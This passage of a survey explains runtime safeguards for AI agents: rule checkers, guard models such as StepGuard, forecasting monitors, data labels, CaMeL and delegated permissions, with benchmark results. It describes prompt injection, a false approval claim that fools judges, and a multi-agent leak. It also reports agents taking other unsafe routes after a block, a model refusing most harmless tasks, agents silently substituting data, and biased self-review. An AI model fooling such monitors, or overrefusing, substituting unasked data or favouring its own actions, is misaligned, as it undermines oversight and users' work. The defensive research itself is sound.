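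The rule about payments and confirmations fails the test. If the check allows a payment, the confirmation may never follow. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with a run that might have complied.

Ray also asks whether a program can analyse the rules before anyone uses them. A developer would want to know, for instance, whether a rule can ever block anything, since one that can't is probably a mistake. If the rules use two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero, no algorithm can answer this question in every case. If counters only go up and the rules compare them only with fixed numbers, an algorithm can always answer it, though it may take a long time.

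P2 is in the second group. Each day has its own total, so no counter has to go down. With a limit of 100, the analysis can treat all totals above 100 as the same. It also needs to consider only one recipient, because transfers to one don't affect the total for another.

#### When a model has to judge

P1 is harder because no database records whether an email contains personal information. A model has to judge, and it will miss some violations and block some harmless emails. Making the model stricter reduces missed violations but blocks more harmless emails. Ray shows that for any given rate of missed violations, there is a minimum rate of false blocks that no combination of checks using the same information can improve on.

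Small error rates also add up over a long task. If a task has *H* steps and the chance of any violation must stay below δ, the simplest method limits the miss rate at each step to δ/*H*. For 20 steps and a 5% limit, that is 0.25% per step. Ray's method needs at least 399 examples of violations to set a threshold this strict without blocking everything. A developer can avoid dividing by *H* by setting the threshold on recordings of whole tasks, but the recordings must be representative of the tasks the agent will do.

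Ray had 23 models judge 97 ordinary requests and 35 attacker goals from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. At a target miss rate of 5%, every judge blocked everything because there were too few violations to set a threshold. At 10%, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of the harmless requests. The judges saw only short instructions without the surrounding conversation, so false-block rates on real tool calls could be quite different.

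A guarantee based on ordinary violations also doesn't hold against an attacker who can influence what the judge reads. When Ray added a short false claim of prior approval, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

#### How blocking changes what the agent does

Ray then ran a small agent through 949 tasks under each of three conditions, with no check and with two different models as judges.

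| Judge | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Model with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |
| Model with 7 billion parameters | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |

The smaller judge prevented most attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. The larger one interfered much less, but it reduced attacks by so little that the drop could be due to chance.

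A developer could not have worked out these drawbacks from recordings of the unguarded agent, and Ray proves that this holds in general. Imagine two agents that behave identically until a check first blocks them. One then stops, while the other tries something else that breaks the policy. The check has to block the second agent more often, and some of those blocks will stop harmless actions, but recordings made without the check look the same for both agents.

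In a further comparison of 389 matched tasks, 5 attacks succeeded only with the smaller judge in place and 34 only without it. For the larger judge, the figures were 22 and 29. Ray concludes that blocking sometimes led the agent into an attack it would otherwise have avoided, although variation between runs may explain some of these cases.

Dantas and colleagues describe a more extreme result from a study that used τ-bench. The guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe ways to proceed. In most settings, they reached the right result without a violation in fewer than one task in 20. Dantas and colleagues call this effect the "verifier tax" and caution that the finding rests on a single study. By contrast, agents on the same benchmark usually completed more tasks with Agent-C than without it. The size of the tax evidently depends on the rules and on what the agent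 does after a refusal.

### A wrong rule, enforced perfectly

A proof or a solver can guarantee only that the system follows the rule as written. Suppose the user says "no more than 100 a day" and a model translates this into P2, which applies the limit to each recipient separately. The assistant sends 60 to the landlord, 30 to the electricity company and 20 to a friend. The monitor allows all three transfers because each recipient's total is under 100. The log shows full compliance, but the user is 10 over her limit. With ten recipients, the same rule would let the assistant send 1,000 a day. A proof in Lean would confirm that the program applies the limit for each recipient correctly, and Ray's analysis would confirm that the rule can block something.

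A rule can also have the right logic but define its terms too narrowly. Schneider notes that a ban on sending after reading works only if "send" covers every way of sending a message, including ones "buried deep within the bowels of the target", so whoever writes the rule has to find them all.

Rules can also be too strict. Sankar and colleagues drafted LeanGuard's policies for τ²-bench with the help of a model and corrected them by hand. One of their shop rules, which limits how often an agent can modify an order, is stricter than the benchmark's own policy, and calls broke it 158 times. With explained refusals, the share of shop tasks completed fell from 73.9% to 66.0%, while the shares for airline and telecom tasks rose slightly. The strict rule may account for part of the drop in shop tasks.

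Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C rules from the shop's plain-English policy. Its rules differed from the handwritten ones mainly by adding redundant checks. With Qwen3-8B, both sets of rules resulted in 100% conformance and 42.1% of tasks completed.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Agent-C would reach 100% on any rules it received if the researchers scored the runs against those same rules. The equal completion rate suggests that the model's rules were not too strict. But the test reveals little about whether any rules were missing, because it used only ordinary customers, who rarely ask for anything forbidden. When OpenAI's o1 wrote rules for AgentSpec, some of them were too narrow.

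Dantas and colleagues report much worse results for translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations had the right meaning. Current models probably do better, and planning problems differ from safety rules. But the errors are hard to spot, because most of the wrong translations still have correct syntax and would pass a syntax check.

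Schneider recommends testing a formal rule on concrete scenarios as one remedy. For the transfer limit, a developer could show the user two cases, one where 60, 30 and 20 go to the same person and one where they go to three different people, and ask which transfers should go through. A limit for each recipient and a limit on the total give different results in the second case, so her answer would show which one she meant.

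## Models that judge or predict unsafe steps

No program can check "do not share more than necessary" the way it checks a spending limit. Suppose the inbox assistant's owner sets this constraint and asks the assistant to tell a plumber when she will be home. Her calendar shows a hospital appointment until three. "She will be home after three" respects the constraint, while "She will be back from hospital at three" breaks it. Both messages go to the same person through the same tool, so the harness needs something that can judge what the plumber needs to know.

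A guard model is a language model that judges whether another agent's steps are unsafe. In *AgentTrust* (2026), hand-written rules correctly classified 48% of a set of unfamiliar actions, while a general-purpose model correctly classified about 84% to 85% and blocked almost no harmless actions. The model alone did not beat the rules on familiar kinds of action, so a rule is still the better choice wherever a developer can write one.

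### What a guard receives and returns

A guard usually checks a tool call at the same point as a rule would. TS-Guard, which Mou, Xue and colleagues introduced in *ToolSafe* (2026), receives the user's request, the agent's earlier actions and their results, the proposed call and any available tool descriptions. It writes a short analysis, then judges whether the request is harmful and whether the call is connected to an attack in something the agent has read, and rates the call as safe, controversial or unsafe.

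These inputs don't include a separate list of constraints, so the harness should add the constraints from its own record in case compaction has removed them from the history.

The way a harness responds to a guard's alarm affects how many legitimate tasks the agent completes. Mou and colleagues tested TS-Guard with a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark. The agent completed 21% of its legitimate tasks when the harness ended the run at the first alarm, and 43% when the harness returned the guard's analysis and let the agent try again. About 1% of attacks succeeded either way, compared with 56% without a guard. On another benchmark, returning the full analysis cut the attack success rate from 86.5% to 7%, while returning only the safety rating cut it to 26%.

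### How StepGuard learns

In *StepGuard* (August 2026), Zheng, Li and colleagues present a guard with 4 billion parameters. They set out to solve two problems: recordings of unsafe actions are scarce, and existing guards tend to block too much or miss too much.

For the first problem, they built a generator of training examples called StepGen:

1. It picks a type of risk, a type of mistake, a type of harm and 8 to 15 tools. A language model then writes a plan with exactly one action at which the agent first goes wrong.
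2. The model acts out the plan, playing both the agent and its tools.
3. StepGen goes back to the moment before the unsafe action and writes two other endings. In one the agent refuses, and in the other it notices the risk and continues safely.
4. It writes a separate, harmless task that uses the same tools.
5. It labels every action as safe or unsafe, with reasons, and discards groups of examples that fail its quality checks.

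The three endings share the same history, so a guard can't distinguish them by detecting suspicious text and has to evaluate the agent's actions. The harmless task keeps the guard from learning that a tool, such as a payment tool, is dangerous in itself.

The same model wrote StepGuard's training examples, labelled them and judged their quality, so its blind spots may have passed into them. About 63% of the examples involve instructions planted in material the agent reads, so StepGuard was trained much more on hostile content than on cases of an owner's forgotten request.

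#### Balancing the two kinds of error

Zheng and colleagues first trained a small Qwen model to imitate 3,000 examples. The resulting guard recognised 91.1% of unsafe examples but only 69.3% of safe ones, so it would have blocked a lot of legitimate work.

They then used reinforcement learning on 4,000 more examples. The model earned half a point for a correct verdict and another half for also naming the right source of risk. To correct the imbalance, the training software gave more weight to whichever class the guard was currently judging worse. If the target is equal accuracy, the weight on safe examples is roughly:

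*w* = 1 + 2 × max(accuracy on unsafe − accuracy on safe, 0)

With accuracies of 90% and 80%, *w* is 1.2, so safe examples count for 20% more. The extra weight disappears as the gap closes.

| Training | Safe examples judged correctly | Unsafe examples judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.3% | 91.1% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 75.3% | 88.3% |
| Fixed extra weight on safe examples | 85.4% | 77.5% |
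| Adjusted weight (StepGuard) | 78.4% | 86.4% |

The gain over ordinary reinforcement learning looks small here, but it was larger with a working agent. On AgentDojo, the share of legitimate tasks completed rose from 85.3% to 90.7%, while the share of attacks that succeeded rose by only 0.3 percentage points.

### StepGuard and its rivals

Zheng and colleagues tested several guards with the same agent, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. The attacks in AgentDojo and AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks, are planted instructions. In AgentHarm, the user asks for something harmful, and the harm score measures how far the agent complies.

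| Guard | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentHarm: harm score | AgentHarm: completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 89.7% | 21.2% | 73.3% | 22.8 | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, no guard training | 12.3% | 93.0% | 15.7% | 70.0% | 14.0 | 67.3% |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 18.1% | 85.3% | 20.0% | 70.0% | 1.3 | 18.7% |
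| TS-Guard | 6.2% | 92.8% | 13.8% | 70.0% | 5.4 | 58.4% |
| StepGuard | 1.2% | 90.7% | 9.3% | 66.7% | 3.4 | 52.8% |

On AgentDojo, StepGuard stopped nearly all attacks without reducing the agent's useful work. On AgentDyn, it more than halved the number of successful attacks but lowered the task completion rate by 6.6 points. Each check took 0.6 seconds on average, which added about 2.5 seconds to an AgentDojo task, or 7% of its running time.

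Zheng and colleagues measure completion on AgentHarm's benign tasks, so the fall from 70.9% to 52.8% means the agent lost about a quarter of the legitimate work it would otherwise have finished. Mou and colleagues also report a completion score on this benchmark, but theirs covers harmful requests, so a lower score is better. ShieldAgent-THU achieved the lowest harm score largely by stopping the agent from doing much at all.

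StepGuard's mistakes on recorded examples suggest why this happens. Of its 307 false alarms, 44% were about legitimate uses of sensitive tools, and another 26% were about suspicious material the agent had handled safely.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to TS-Guard because Zheng and colleagues did not show the agent the guard's reasons after a block. Showing them had made a large difference in the tests by Mou and colleagues. The set-up can change results a great deal. With GPT-4o as the agent and the guard's output returned to it, ShieldAgent-THU let 1.4% of AgentDojo attacks succeed, against 18.1% in this comparison.

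#### A test on unfamiliar recordings

Zheng and colleagues also tested the guards on 100 recordings from an NVIDIA dataset that they had not used for training. People labelled each recording by what the agent had done. Fifty contained an unsafe action, 25 contained an attack that the agent had not acted on, and 25 were ordinary.

On 100 recordings, half of them unsafe, StepGuard judged 82% correctly. TS-Guard scored 56% and AgentDoG, another agent guard, scored 57%, not far above the 50% that calling every recording unsafe would have scored. The published scores for these two guards imply that TS-Guard caught only 17 of the 50 unsafe recordings, while AgentDoG caught 34 but also flagged 27 of the 50 safe ones. StepGuard caught 44 of the unsafe recordings and flagged 12 of the safe ones.

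TS-Guard had averaged 84% on two benchmarks of single tool calls, so a good benchmark score is weak evidence of a guard's accuracy elsewhere. Part of its drop may come from the change in task, since Mou and colleagues built it to judge single calls and these labels apply to whole recordings. StepGuard transferred much better, but it was tested on only one new source, and with 100 recordings its true accuracy could plausibly be between about 74% and 90%. Developers should therefore test any guard on recordings of the agent it will monitor, including many of harmless work.

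The language of a user's request can change a guard's verdicts. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), ShieldAgent blocked 44% of harmless steps when the request was in English and about 36% when it was in German. TS-Guard blocked too many steps in German and Turkish, and too few in Swahili.

### Estimating the chance of a later violation

Guarantees from runtime monitoring cover only single steps or short stretches of a task, according to the survey by Dantas and colleagues. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), earlier called Pro2Guard, tries to predict violations further ahead. The paper gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Turning on the stove and going to fetch a parcel are each harmless on their own, but the danger builds up while the robot is away.

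The developer chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each possible combination is a state. ProbGuard counts how often one state follows another in recordings, and adds a small amount to the count for every possible transition so that rare ones don't get a probability of zero. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

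A simplified version with invented numbers needs three states.

| Current state | Next: away | Next: safe | Next: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away: stove on, robot gone for under ten minutes | 70% | 24% | 6% |
| Safe: robot back, stove off | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Unsafe: stove on, robot gone for ten minutes | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Let *p* be the chance that a robot now in "away" ends up in "unsafe". It gets there at the next step with a probability of 6%. With a probability of 70% it is still away and faces the same chance *p* again:

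*p* = 0.06 + 0.70*p*, so *p* = 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.20

The chance of staying safe is 80%. ProbGuard intervenes when this chance falls below a threshold θ, so it would intervene at θ = 0.9 but not at θ = 0.7. A monitor that predicted only one step ahead would estimate the risk at 6%.

One weakness in this example is that a robot that left one minute ago gets the same 20% risk as one that left nine minutes ago, because both are in the state "away". Adding the fact "gone for more than five minutes" would separate them, but every added fact can double the number of states, and the developer then needs more recordings.

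Wang, Wei and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. Each time ProbGuard raised an alarm, it either stopped the run or added a warning to the agent's context.

| Response | θ | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
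| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warnings balanced safety and task completion much better than stops did. But completion still fell with warnings, so preventing violations did not lead to more finished tasks overall.

ProbGuard warned of a collision up to 38.66 seconds ahead in a driving simulator whose controller was not a language model. It did so at θ = 0.7, where it also raised an alarm in every safe run, so its alarms did not distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones. At θ = 0.5, it raised false alarms in 75% of safe runs. At θ = 0.3, it raised none, but its average warning before a violation ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds, depending on the scenario. Wang, Wei and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 recordings, although a formal guarantee for the driving scenarios would have required at least 185.

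#### Forecasts written by a language model

A language model can also forecast consequences without a table of states. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with four models in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. On digital workflows, blocking actions forecast to have bad consequences raised every model's score for following safety policies by 3 to 10 points out of 100, but used 6.3 times as many tokens. When the agent could consult the forecasts but was free to ignore them, the score rose for two models and fell for two. On household tasks, blocking had mixed results.

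The forecasts also became less reliable at longer range, where they would be most useful. Zhao and colleagues found that safety gains could persist even after they had corrupted the forecasts. Some of the benefit may therefore come from making the agent reconsider, which a prompt that uses less compute might also achieve.

### A monitor with a fallback

Stopping an agent doesn't help if it is driving a car toward an obstacle. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al.) presents ReGuard, which learns a monitor together with a fallback policy that replaces unsafe actions. Both use a value from control theory, the best safety margin the agent can still achieve if it does everything possible from now on to avoid failure. A negative value means failure is unavoidable, so if an action would make the value negative, the fallback policy takes over before the agent can carry it out.

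One of their tests shows why timing matters. A shopping assistant has a budget of $50 and a cart with seven items, and it can remove five of them before checkout. The table shows what a Llama agent did without a guard. The last column gives the lowest total the agent could still reach, calculated from the prices.

| Item removed | Cart total | Lowest total still possible at checkout |
|---|---|---|
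| None yet | $469.89 | $31.46 |
| $68.50 | $401.39 | $31.46 |
| $23.95 | $377.44 | $31.46 |
| $14.47 | $362.97 | $50.99 |
| $34.00 | $328.97 | $118.98 |
| $209.99 | $118.98 | $118.98 |

The third removal made it impossible to meet the budget, by a margin of 99 cents. An ideal monitor would have rejected that removal, and the fallback would have removed one of the expensive items instead. A monitor that looked one step ahead would have flagged a problem only at the last removal, when every choice exceeded the budget. Pandya and colleagues found the same problem in simulated driving. Pairing a next-step monitor with a good recovery policy helped little, because the monitor handed over control too late.

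ReGuard kept seven of eight carts within budget, compared with five for the Llama agent. GPT-4o also kept seven within budget without special training, so the shopping test provides little evidence about whether ReGuard is worth the effort. In driving, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77% of runs, compared with 44% for the best alternative without privileged information.

The method needs a simulator and a fixed definition of failure, and an owner who says "don't touch the billing folder" halfway through a task provides neither. An inbox assistant also already has a decent fallback, which is to leave the mail alone.

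### When the guard and the agent fail together

A guard is useful only if it is right when the agent is wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged the same factual claims. If the two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is:

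*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Take error rates of 10% and 5%. With independent errors, both models accept 0.5% of false claims. With ρ = 0.36, they accept 2.9%.

A common remedy is to choose the second model from a different developer's family. In one set of tests by Gorbett and colleagues, this lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, which would reduce the joint errors in the example from 2.9% to 2.2%. Keeping the same family but halving the second model's error rate would reduce them to 1.9%. The share of false claims that both models accepted barely differed, at 9.8% for pairs from the same family and 8.9% for pairs from different families. With a second method, the share was slightly higher for pairs from different families. These tests used factual claims rather than tool calls, but the same arithmetic applies, so developers should prioritize a guard's accuracy over choosing one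 from a different family.

Agents can also be biased when they review their own work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rate an action as safer when it appears as their own earlier turn than when a user presents the same action in a new conversation. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted instruction. Telling the model that it had written the code did not by itself have this effect. The harness can therefore avoid much of the bias by sending the proposed action to a fresh context. Developers can easily miss the bias because it is weak or absent on the fixed examples they typically use to test monitors.

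#### Text aimed at the guard

A guard that reads the agent's history also reads any hostile text in it. In Ray's tests, a short false claim of prior approval made most judges miss many more violations. Hostile text can also cause false alarms. Mou and colleagues found that many guards flagged harmless calls just because the history contained an injection.

Adding guards doesn't help much if they all rely on the same text. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) gives the example of three models that check a payment by reading the same invoice email, and concludes that they amount to one monitor. Checking the payment against the company's own record of the supplier would add independent evidence. For the inbox assistant, a second guard could be given only the owner's messages and the proposed call. It would miss some context, but a planted email could influence it only through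 the call.

### Setting the threshold

Unsafe calls are rare in ordinary work, so even a good guard produces mostly false alarms. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* reports that TS-Guard caught 89.2% of unsafe steps and flagged 7.1% of harmless ones. If 5 calls in 1,000 are unsafe, a guard with these rates would catch four or five of them and flag about 71 harmless calls, so more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

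The harness can treat the same rating differently depending on the action, for example by blocking a deletion that the guard rates "controversial" but allowing a search with that rating. In *AgentTrust*, an action that the model flags as doubtful leads at most to a warning or a review.

If a guard returns a probability, a developer can set the blocking threshold by comparing the harm of a false block with the harm of a missed violation. Suppose a false block takes one minute of the owner's time and a wrongly deleted email takes an hour. Blocking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a violation exceeds 1/61, or about 1.6%. StepGuard returns only a verdict, so a harness can't apply this rule to it directly. ProbGuard returns a probability, but estimates based on 30 recordings are too rough for a 1.6% threshold.

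## Permissions and data labels that travel between agents

Rules and guard models check an action when an agent proposes it. In a team of agents, that agent may be several handoffs away from the person who set the constraint, and every handoff relies on a model to repeat the constraint. Labels and permissions, two older ideas from computer security, avoid this reliance on models. A label is a tag that software attaches to data to restrict where the data may go. A permission is a record of what an agent may do. The agent can pass the permission on with part of its task, and can narrow it but not broaden it.

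### A confidential file and its label

Suppose a company director has a team of agents write a note about a supplier. Ana, Ben and Carla may read the confidential contract, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read the price list. Each piece of data is labeled with the set of people who may read it.

| Step | Label |
|---|---|
| The reading agent opens the contract | Ana, Ben, Carla |
| It opens the price list | Ben, Carla, Dev |
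| It writes a summary of both | Ben, Carla |
| It saves the summary in shared memory | Ben, Carla (stored with the summary) |
| The email agent loads the summary and writes to Ben | Ben, Carla: the software sends the email |
| The email agent writes to Ana | Ben, Carla: the software blocks the email |

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out the two rules at work here. Only people who may read both sources may read data *z* derived from *x* and *y*:

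readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

And a tool may send data *d* to a set of recipients *R* only if all of them are among its readers:

*R* ⊆ readers(*d*)

No agent had to mention that the contract was confidential, and the email agent didn't need to know it. The block on Ana may still be a mistake, because the summary might contain nothing from the price list. Software can't reliably tell which inputs a model used, so it assumes the model used all of them. As agents combine more sources, fewer people are allowed to read the results, a problem known as label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much an output reveals about each source.

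Other labels, like those Motwani tested on memory entries, record whether data is trustworthy. Anything a model writes after reading an untrusted web page is also untrusted.

### CaMeL and its extension to several agents

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted data away from the model that decides what to do. It works in four steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a program that calls the tools. It never sees what the tools return.
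2. An interpreter runs the program. If a step requires reading untrusted text, a separate model without tools does the reading.
3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may receive it.
4. Before each tool call, it checks these records against the tool's policy.

A planted instruction can change the content of a value or influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new action.

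Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that this protection can fail when agents work together, even if they all use CaMeL. In their demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and the applicant database contained a planted instruction. The coordinator's planning model never saw the database text, but its program inserted the summary into a message to a notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. As a result, the notification agent also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

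The multi-CaMeL extension splits each message into an instruction and a set of named values. The instruction must not depend on any tool's output, and the receiving planning model can't see the values. The interpreter enforces this split, and the values keep their labels when they pass to the next agent.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attack runs per model and configuration. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. The table compares this protection with its drawbacks in ordinary tasks.

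| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Tasks completed: no CaMeL | Tasks completed: CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed: multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

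GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two models that most needed protection, also had the largest drops in useful work completed. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, though attacks designed specifically for it might still succeed. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the other 45, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

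The drop in completion rate varies too much among the strongest models to be called modest, as Peters-Gill and colleagues describe it. On a second benchmark, about industrial equipment, multi-CaMeL reduced GPT-5.5's completion rate by 8 points and Fable 5's by about 20.

Most failures occurred because the planning model had to write its program before seeing any data. Some amounted to a lost constraint. When an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or period, it returned data for a similar one, and the parent agent's program continued without detecting the substitution.

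These tests used no tool policies, so the results measure protection against planted instructions, not whether labels would have kept the supplier note from Ana. Multi-CaMeL doesn't yet cover agents that communicate through shared memory, as the reading and email agents do. Its interpreter can also miss some indirect dependencies on untrusted data.

### Labels that persist in memory

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) extends labels to results that an agent saves for later requests. For each request, a planning model writes one complete plan. Before any tool runs, a checker follows the labels through the plan and rejects it if confidential data would reach a tool not cleared for it, or if untrusted data would reach a tool that requires trusted input.

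The checker also labels actions that depend on a condition. If an agent emails Dev only when the contract price exceeds a million, the email reveals something about the price even if its only text is "hello", so the checker gives the email the same label as the price.

SPA stores each result with its label. Later planning models receive only a description, such as "payment details from the Acme invoice", and SPA retrieves the stored value and its label when the plan runs. In the paper's example, an agent saves an invoice containing an attacker's account number, and the next day the user asks the agent to pay it. If the payment tool requires trusted input, SPA rejects the plan. It would also reject a payment to the genuine account if that account number came from an untrusted email.

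This strictness makes agents complete fewer tasks. With gpt-5.4-nano, a small model, turning on the label checks reduced task completion on AgentDojo from 53.0% to 29.0%, and from 62.5% to 35.3% in a version that spreads each task over several requests. Attack success fell from 0.4% to zero on the original tasks, or four fewer successful attacks in 949 runs, and from 0.3% to 0.2% on the multi-request version.

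The labels prevented so few attacks because planning in advance had already stopped nearly all of them. The benchmark's attacks mostly plant instructions, so they hardly test the main purpose of trust labels, which is to stop false data such as the attacker's account number. The labels may therefore be more useful than they appear in these results.

### Who can lift a label

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons overstate the drawbacks of labels. Real agents often ask a person before every consequential action, whereas with label checks they need to ask only when an action fails the policy. With o3-mini, an agent that asked every time completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without needing approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES, an earlier label-tracking system, and 59.1% for Prudentia, their own agent, which takes the policies into account when planning.

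Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse an untrusted document, which relabels it as trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But a user who doesn't read the whole email may unknowingly endorse an instruction that an attacker planted near the end. The tests assumed that people would catch every attack, so they can't show how often this would happen.

Rearranging the agents doesn't remove the need to lift labels. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated, without a language model, how labels spread through teams of agents. Labels spread less when there were more agents, when agents could contact each other directly, and when only a few agents had the sensitive tools. No arrangement stopped the spread, and larger teams have more connections to monitor.

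*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, which uses a model to decide when to lift a restriction. FlowSeal labels private records by owner and intercepts every attempt to write or share data. When needed, a separate model compares the proposed text with the protected records. That model doesn't see the conversation, so a person requesting the data can't persuade it directly.

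Such a check could let Ana receive a summary that revealed no prices. In tests, FlowSeal leaked at most 3.3% of protected items and completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, while the best alternative completed 75.9%. Its weak point is that it again relies on a model to detect what a text reveals.

### Permissions that can only become narrower

Labels restrict data, but they don't limit what else an agent can do. To send Ben the note, the email agent needs permission to write to Ben, not the coordinator's access to the whole mailbox.

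*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes three digital records, called tokens. One identifies the user and another identifies the agent. The user signs the third, which sets what the agent may do and for how long. Before granting access, a service checks that this third token refers to a valid user and a valid agent.

When agents delegate to each other, the service also has to know that no agent passed on more than it had. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, uses a chain of signed blocks for this. The user or the system that starts the task signs the first block, which sets the allowed actions, a budget, an expiry time and the maximum number of handoffs. Each agent that delegates adds a block naming the recipient, the purpose and the reduced permission. For the supplier note, the chain could look like this:

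| Signed by | Recipient | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| The director | Coordinating agent | Read the supplier folder and email Ben or Carla until 18:00 |
| The coordinating agent | Email agent | Email Ben until 17:00 |

The email agent presents this chain when it calls the mail tool. In the procedure that *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes, verification starts with the most recent block and works back:

1. It checks the coordinating agent's signature, which would no longer match if anyone had altered the block.
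2. It compares the email agent's permission with the coordinator's. If the coordinator had added Dev, the chain would be invalid.
3. It checks that nobody has revoked the permission at any stage.
4. It checks the signature on the original permission against the issuer's key.

The mail tool can then compare the request with the email agent's own permission. Even if the coordinator's message is a vague "send this to the team", the tool will not email Carla. *AGENTCAP* repeats the check on every call, so a revocation applies to the next call.

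OAuth is the standard that many websites use to give apps limited access. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that OAuth's token exchange can record a series of agents but doesn't automatically narrow the permission at each handoff. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), an agent can request a narrower token from a central OAuth server, while newer formats let the agent narrow its own token offline. Revoking a permission offline remains an open problem.

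In Prakash's tests, verification took less than a millisecond even after five handoffs, and the whole protocol added 0.086% to the running time of a team of agents. The software rejected all 600 attempted attacks, including chains with too many handoffs.

These tests show that agents could not exceed their permissions, but not that the permissions were narrow enough. The coordinator may pass on all its permissions because that is easier than working out which ones the email agent needs. Permission to email Ben also doesn't restrict what the email contains, so the team still needs data labels.

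### Constraint State Governance

Li and colleagues, who introduced the term constraint drift, combine labels and permissions with signed constraints in Constraint State Governance. The governance software turns each constraint into a record:

ρ = Sign(*k*, H(*c*), pred, scope, priority, ttl, ν)

H is a hash function, which computes a short fingerprint that changes if the input changes. Suppose the director says that only Ben and Carla may receive supplier prices.

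| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *k* | Identifier | 17 |
| H(*c*) | Fingerprint of the original wording | Fingerprint of the director's sentence |
| pred | Test that a program can run | Everyone receiving data labelled "prices" is Ben or Carla |
| scope | Where the constraint applies | All work on this supplier |
| priority | Its rank if constraints conflict | Mandatory |
| ttl | Expiry | 31 December |
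| ν | Version | 1 |

The software keeps the current state, *B*, outside the agents' contexts. *B* contains the active constraints, each agent's authority, the remaining budgets, the data labels, the revoked permissions and a version number. A second value, *r*, is a fingerprint of the log so far. The software combines them into a digest:

*D* = H(*B* ‖ *r*)

The symbol ‖ means that the two are joined. The software signs *D* and gives it to agents and tools as a state token. If the director adds a constraint, *D* changes, and an agent with an old token can't take a critical action until it gets a new token. Even if a handoff omits the constraint, the software checks the action against it.

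#### The admission algorithm

Before taking a critical action, an agent submits the action, its state token, its permission and its evidence. The table follows the 16 lines of the algorithm as the email agent tries to send Ben the summary.

| Line | What the software does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computes the current digest *D* | Includes the rule about prices |
| 2 | Works out the action's effects | The summary, with its prices, goes to Ben |
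| 3 | Checks that the agent's state token matches *D* | The agent has the latest token |
| 4 | Checks that the permission is valid for this agent | The coordinator granted it and nobody has revoked it |
| 5 | Checks that the effects are within the permission | It covers emails to Ben |
| 6 | Checks the effects against labels and budgets | Ben may read the summary |
| 7 | Runs the test for every active constraint | Ben may receive prices |
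| 8 | Checks the evidence | The director approved the note |
| 9–10 | Runs the action if every check succeeded | The email goes out |
| 11–13 | Otherwise blocks the action | Does not apply |
| 14 | Creates a log entry with the verdict, reason, time, *D*, and fingerprints of the action, permission and evidence | Records why the email was allowed |
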